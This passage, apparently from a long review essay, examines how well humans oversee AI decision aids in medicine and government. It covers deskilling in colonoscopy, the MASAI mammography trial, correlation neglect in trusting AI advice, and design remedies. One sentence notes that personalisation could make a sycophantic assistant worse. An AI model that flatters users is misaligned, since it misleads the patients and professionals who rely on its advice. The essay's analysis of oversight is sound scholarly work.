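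Professionals also fail to use good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 on difficult cases scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, though they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A newer, better model would not necessarily help doctors who cannot tell when to believe it. Officials have a similar problem, as with the probation officers whose overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

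### When oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green found that such policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask.

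Green argues that ineffective oversight also does harm, because it makes flawed systems acceptable. For example, legislators may think a risk score is too unreliable to determine who waits for trial in jail, but approve it anyway because the law gives a judge the final decision. If the judge cannot spot the score's errors, this review does not protect defendants, even though it persuaded legislators to accept the score. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the judge.

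An overseer may also have formal authority to overrule a system but little practical freedom to use it. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether patients who request opioids may be addicted. It searches their record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who learns that a purchase was for a pet can still prescribe the opioid. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers and can lose their licences.

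Some failures are invisible to any individual overseer. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even an attentive nurse cannot calculate such rates when she sees one alert at a time.

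Green therefore wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. If a system violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer would not make it permissible.

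This proposal deals well with failures like the sepsis model's, which only show up in data about many patients. It is less clear how often oversight rules legitimise bad systems, since that depends on whether governments would have rejected those systems without the rules. Public approval can also lead to bad decisions, as when pressure from residents led Flint to drop an effective tool for finding defective pipes. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the errors still helps the people those errors would have affected, so institutional oversight seems better as an addition to individual review than as a replacement.

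### Skill after exposure to AI

An overseer also has to stay good at the task. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

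The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the AI caused it, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100. But the patients were not randomised, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

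A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, it barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. The difference between the first and last phases was not significant in either group.

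Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results can be reconciled if skill lapses while AI is part of the routine and recovers once it is gone. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss of skill, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and more than a year of extra practice may have hidden some decline.

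Even a temporary lapse would matter for oversight, because an overseer works with the system every day, as the Polish doctors did.

### A trial in which collaboration helped

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial whose final results came out in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software estimated each woman's risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

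Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Sánchez reports that the false alarm rate was the same and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. But if the detections were useful, the women gained time and probably more treatment options, which Raz would count towards their autonomy.

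The trial measured what radiologists and software achieved together, so its results do not show that the radiologists' own judgment was intact. Suppose radiologists find 74 of 100 cancers on their own. After some years of using the software, they might find only 68 on their own but 80 with it. The trial would look just as successful as if their skill had improved. Someone would have to test the radiologists without the software to tell the difference.

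*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a smaller study, shows that AI can both correct radiologists' errors and introduce new ones. Radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, they found 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, but correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women instead of 67%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. The researchers had set up the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer, so AI support may not lower the share of cancers found in practice.

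It may be acceptable for radiologists to lose their unaided skill at reading scans, since patients mainly want the tumour found. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with detection than with diagnosis because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it again, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a recommendation to have prostate surgery is more like a diagnosis than a detection. It is even harder to check than a diagnosis, because no later test can show whether the patient weighed continence against survival correctly.

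### Agreement that adds no evidence

Even if the urologist's skills are intact, her agreement with the assistant may add little. She might start out thinking that a tumour is equally likely to be aggressive or slow-growing, so her odds are 1 to 1. A scan then shows a pattern three times as common in aggressive tumours. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by the strength of this evidence and gets 3 to 1, or 75% confidence that the tumour is aggressive.

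She asks an AI system, which has read the same scan and also favours "aggressive" by 3 to 1. If she treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies by three again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. But both readings come from the same scan, so she should still be 75% confident. Multiplying again would be correct if the AI had used an independent test of the same strength. Here, it raises her confidence by 15 points without any new evidence, and if the scan is misleading, both readings are affected.

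Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build it into a mathematical model of a person who takes AI advice. They prove that, for common measures of error:

*benefit of AI advice = value of the new information in it − loss from using it badly*

Whether AI advice improves a person's decisions depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, advice improves their decisions even if they don't account for it. Above one half, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, because they double-count more evidence than they gain. If the overlap is higher still, the person and the AI together never do better than the more accurate of the two alone.

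For example, suppose the urologist's evidence is as precise as what she knew beforehand, and she already has 67% of the AI's evidence. By the model's formulas, the AI's advice helps her only if its evidence is at least 0.68 times as precise as hers. If it is more than about 1.10 times as precise, the AI would do better without her. They should therefore work together only between these two values, which is a surprisingly narrow range.

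The model also implies that a sufficiently accurate AI will always outperform a person who uses it, unless people learn to use its advice better. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends oversight purely as a way to reduce errors. However, Amin and colleagues assume that people ignore the overlap completely, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in fields such as medicine. Their model covers only accuracy, so it cannot settle whether a patient has a claim to decide for himself.

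A second opinion is much more informative when it rests on different evidence. In another of their examples, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a person and flags the disease, the chance that the person has it is about 6.5%. If both flag it based on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

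The urologist is therefore a more useful check when she examines the patient herself or asks about his life than when she only reads the same summary. The patient also has evidence, missing from his medical record, about how he would cope with incontinence.

### What a design has to protect

Buijsman and colleagues ask how designers could preserve people's judgment without giving up the benefits of AI. They focus on autonomy within one field of skill, such as diagnosing patients, and divide it into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in that field. Authentic value-formation is the capacity to develop one's own values and preferences about it. Someone can lose either part in one field and keep it in others. Some losses are harmless, as when a programmer writes worse code alone but much better code with an AI assistant.

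Competence includes knowing when to trust a tool. People can see that a shovel is broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient has moved during a scan. But an AI system's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones, so people cannot easily tell when to question it rather than rely on it.

People's values are at risk because they may absorb an AI system's biases without noticing. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use could shift people's values in the same way. They consider this worse than a loss of skill, since people can relearn a skill but may never realise that their values have changed. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment tested image classification, not values, and there is still little evidence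 of lasting changes in values.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think before they accept advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which such techniques reduced overreliance but made the systems less convenient or satisfying to use. Even so, analysts in the coin-flip trial who had already taken a side still often switched when Claude disagreed. An early judgment does leave a record, so the person and their supervisor can see what the AI changed. But it also takes time, which could reduce the hours the software saves.

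Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explaining the AI's answer made people rely on the AI more without making their joint decisions more accurate. An explanation usually argues for one answer, and a persuasive argument does not help if that answer is wrong. Showing the best case for both options would correct this. The closest evidence comes from Lee's experiment, in which a dissenting AI agent led people to deliberate more, though more deliberation does not show that they decided better. When one treatment is clearly better, showing both cases could make them seem equally strong, so the assistant has to say how strong each one is.

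Designers can also warn people when a system is likely to fail. Buijsman and colleagues describe two kinds of warning, which they call defeaters. Software could warn a doctor that a scan is very different from those the system was trained on, which is a reason to doubt its output. Or it could point out a fact that the system did not take into account, for instance that a vet prescribed some of the painkillers in a NarxCare record. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the benefits is still lacking. Doctors would learn to ignore the warnings if there were too many false alarms, and a missing warning might reassure them too much, as missing prompts seem to have done in the British study. Software also wouldn't warn people about a one-sided summary of ordinary research unless designers had built in a check for that.

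Paying people to be accurate helped only a little in the film quiz. Professionals already have much stronger incentives, but these can encourage the wrong decision, as they do for doctors who use NarxCare. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one. Google's idea of paying reviewers for the errors they find suits scans, because a biopsy can later show who was right, but not the choice between surgery and monitoring, because nobody learns how the patient would have fared with the other option. A hospital could instead require doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, without citing the recommendation itself as a reason.

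Regular practice without AI might preserve skills, as simulator training does for pilots, but Buijsman and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this for AI. Such practice could also harm patients. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors performed 100 colonoscopies without AI for practice, they might miss adenomas in about 14 more patients. The increase would be smaller for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whom AI did not measurably help, and practising on recorded cases would avoid it.

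Learning about AI does not replace such practice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Buijsman and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by giving people their own task instead of having them correct a machine. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In another Swedish mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. A scan with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. The radiologists kept practising the whole task, and the AI could not influence their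 first reading. They still looked at the same images as the AI, so they may have shared some of its errors, and resolving disagreements took time.

To protect values, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make people stop and reflect. The assistant could ask the patient how much he minds each side effect, ask again a week later, and show him both answers together. If he cared less about continence the second time, he could consider whether he had changed his mind for good reasons. Nobody has shown that this works over long periods, and people who find it annoying may click through without thinking. Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, which could help the patient but might make a sycophantic assistant worse.

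Paula Subías-Beltrán and Irene Unceta's *Asking the right questions* offers an audit for deciding which of these remedies a system needs. Its 39 questions link design choices to their effects on autonomy. According to Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*, managers, business teams, developers and designers share responsibility for the answers. This could stop each group from assuming that another has dealt with the matter. But like the EU expert group's assessment list, the audit relies on organisations to judge themselves, and a hospital could answer every question sincerely without testing whether its doctors catch the system's mistakes.

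### What people want to keep for themselves

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would give to an AI agent that could do them completely. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). The average was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. Physical health averaged 1.95. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

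Many participants who were open to using AI wanted it to do most of the work and leave the important decisions to them. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this a preference for bounded autonomy. However, participants explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or final authority in only 8.8% of the written answers, while they asked the AI to help or work alongside them in 66.2%. Some may have taken their final say for granted, but the answers are still better evidence that people want to take part in a task than that they insist on having the last word.

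Trust in the AI was strongly associated with how much people wanted to delegate. This is a reason to be cautious about using these preferences to set limits on delegation, because trust can be misplaced, as it was among the radiologists who had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. The scenarios were hypothetical, and most participants knew a lot about AI and used it often, so other people may want to delegate more or less than they did.
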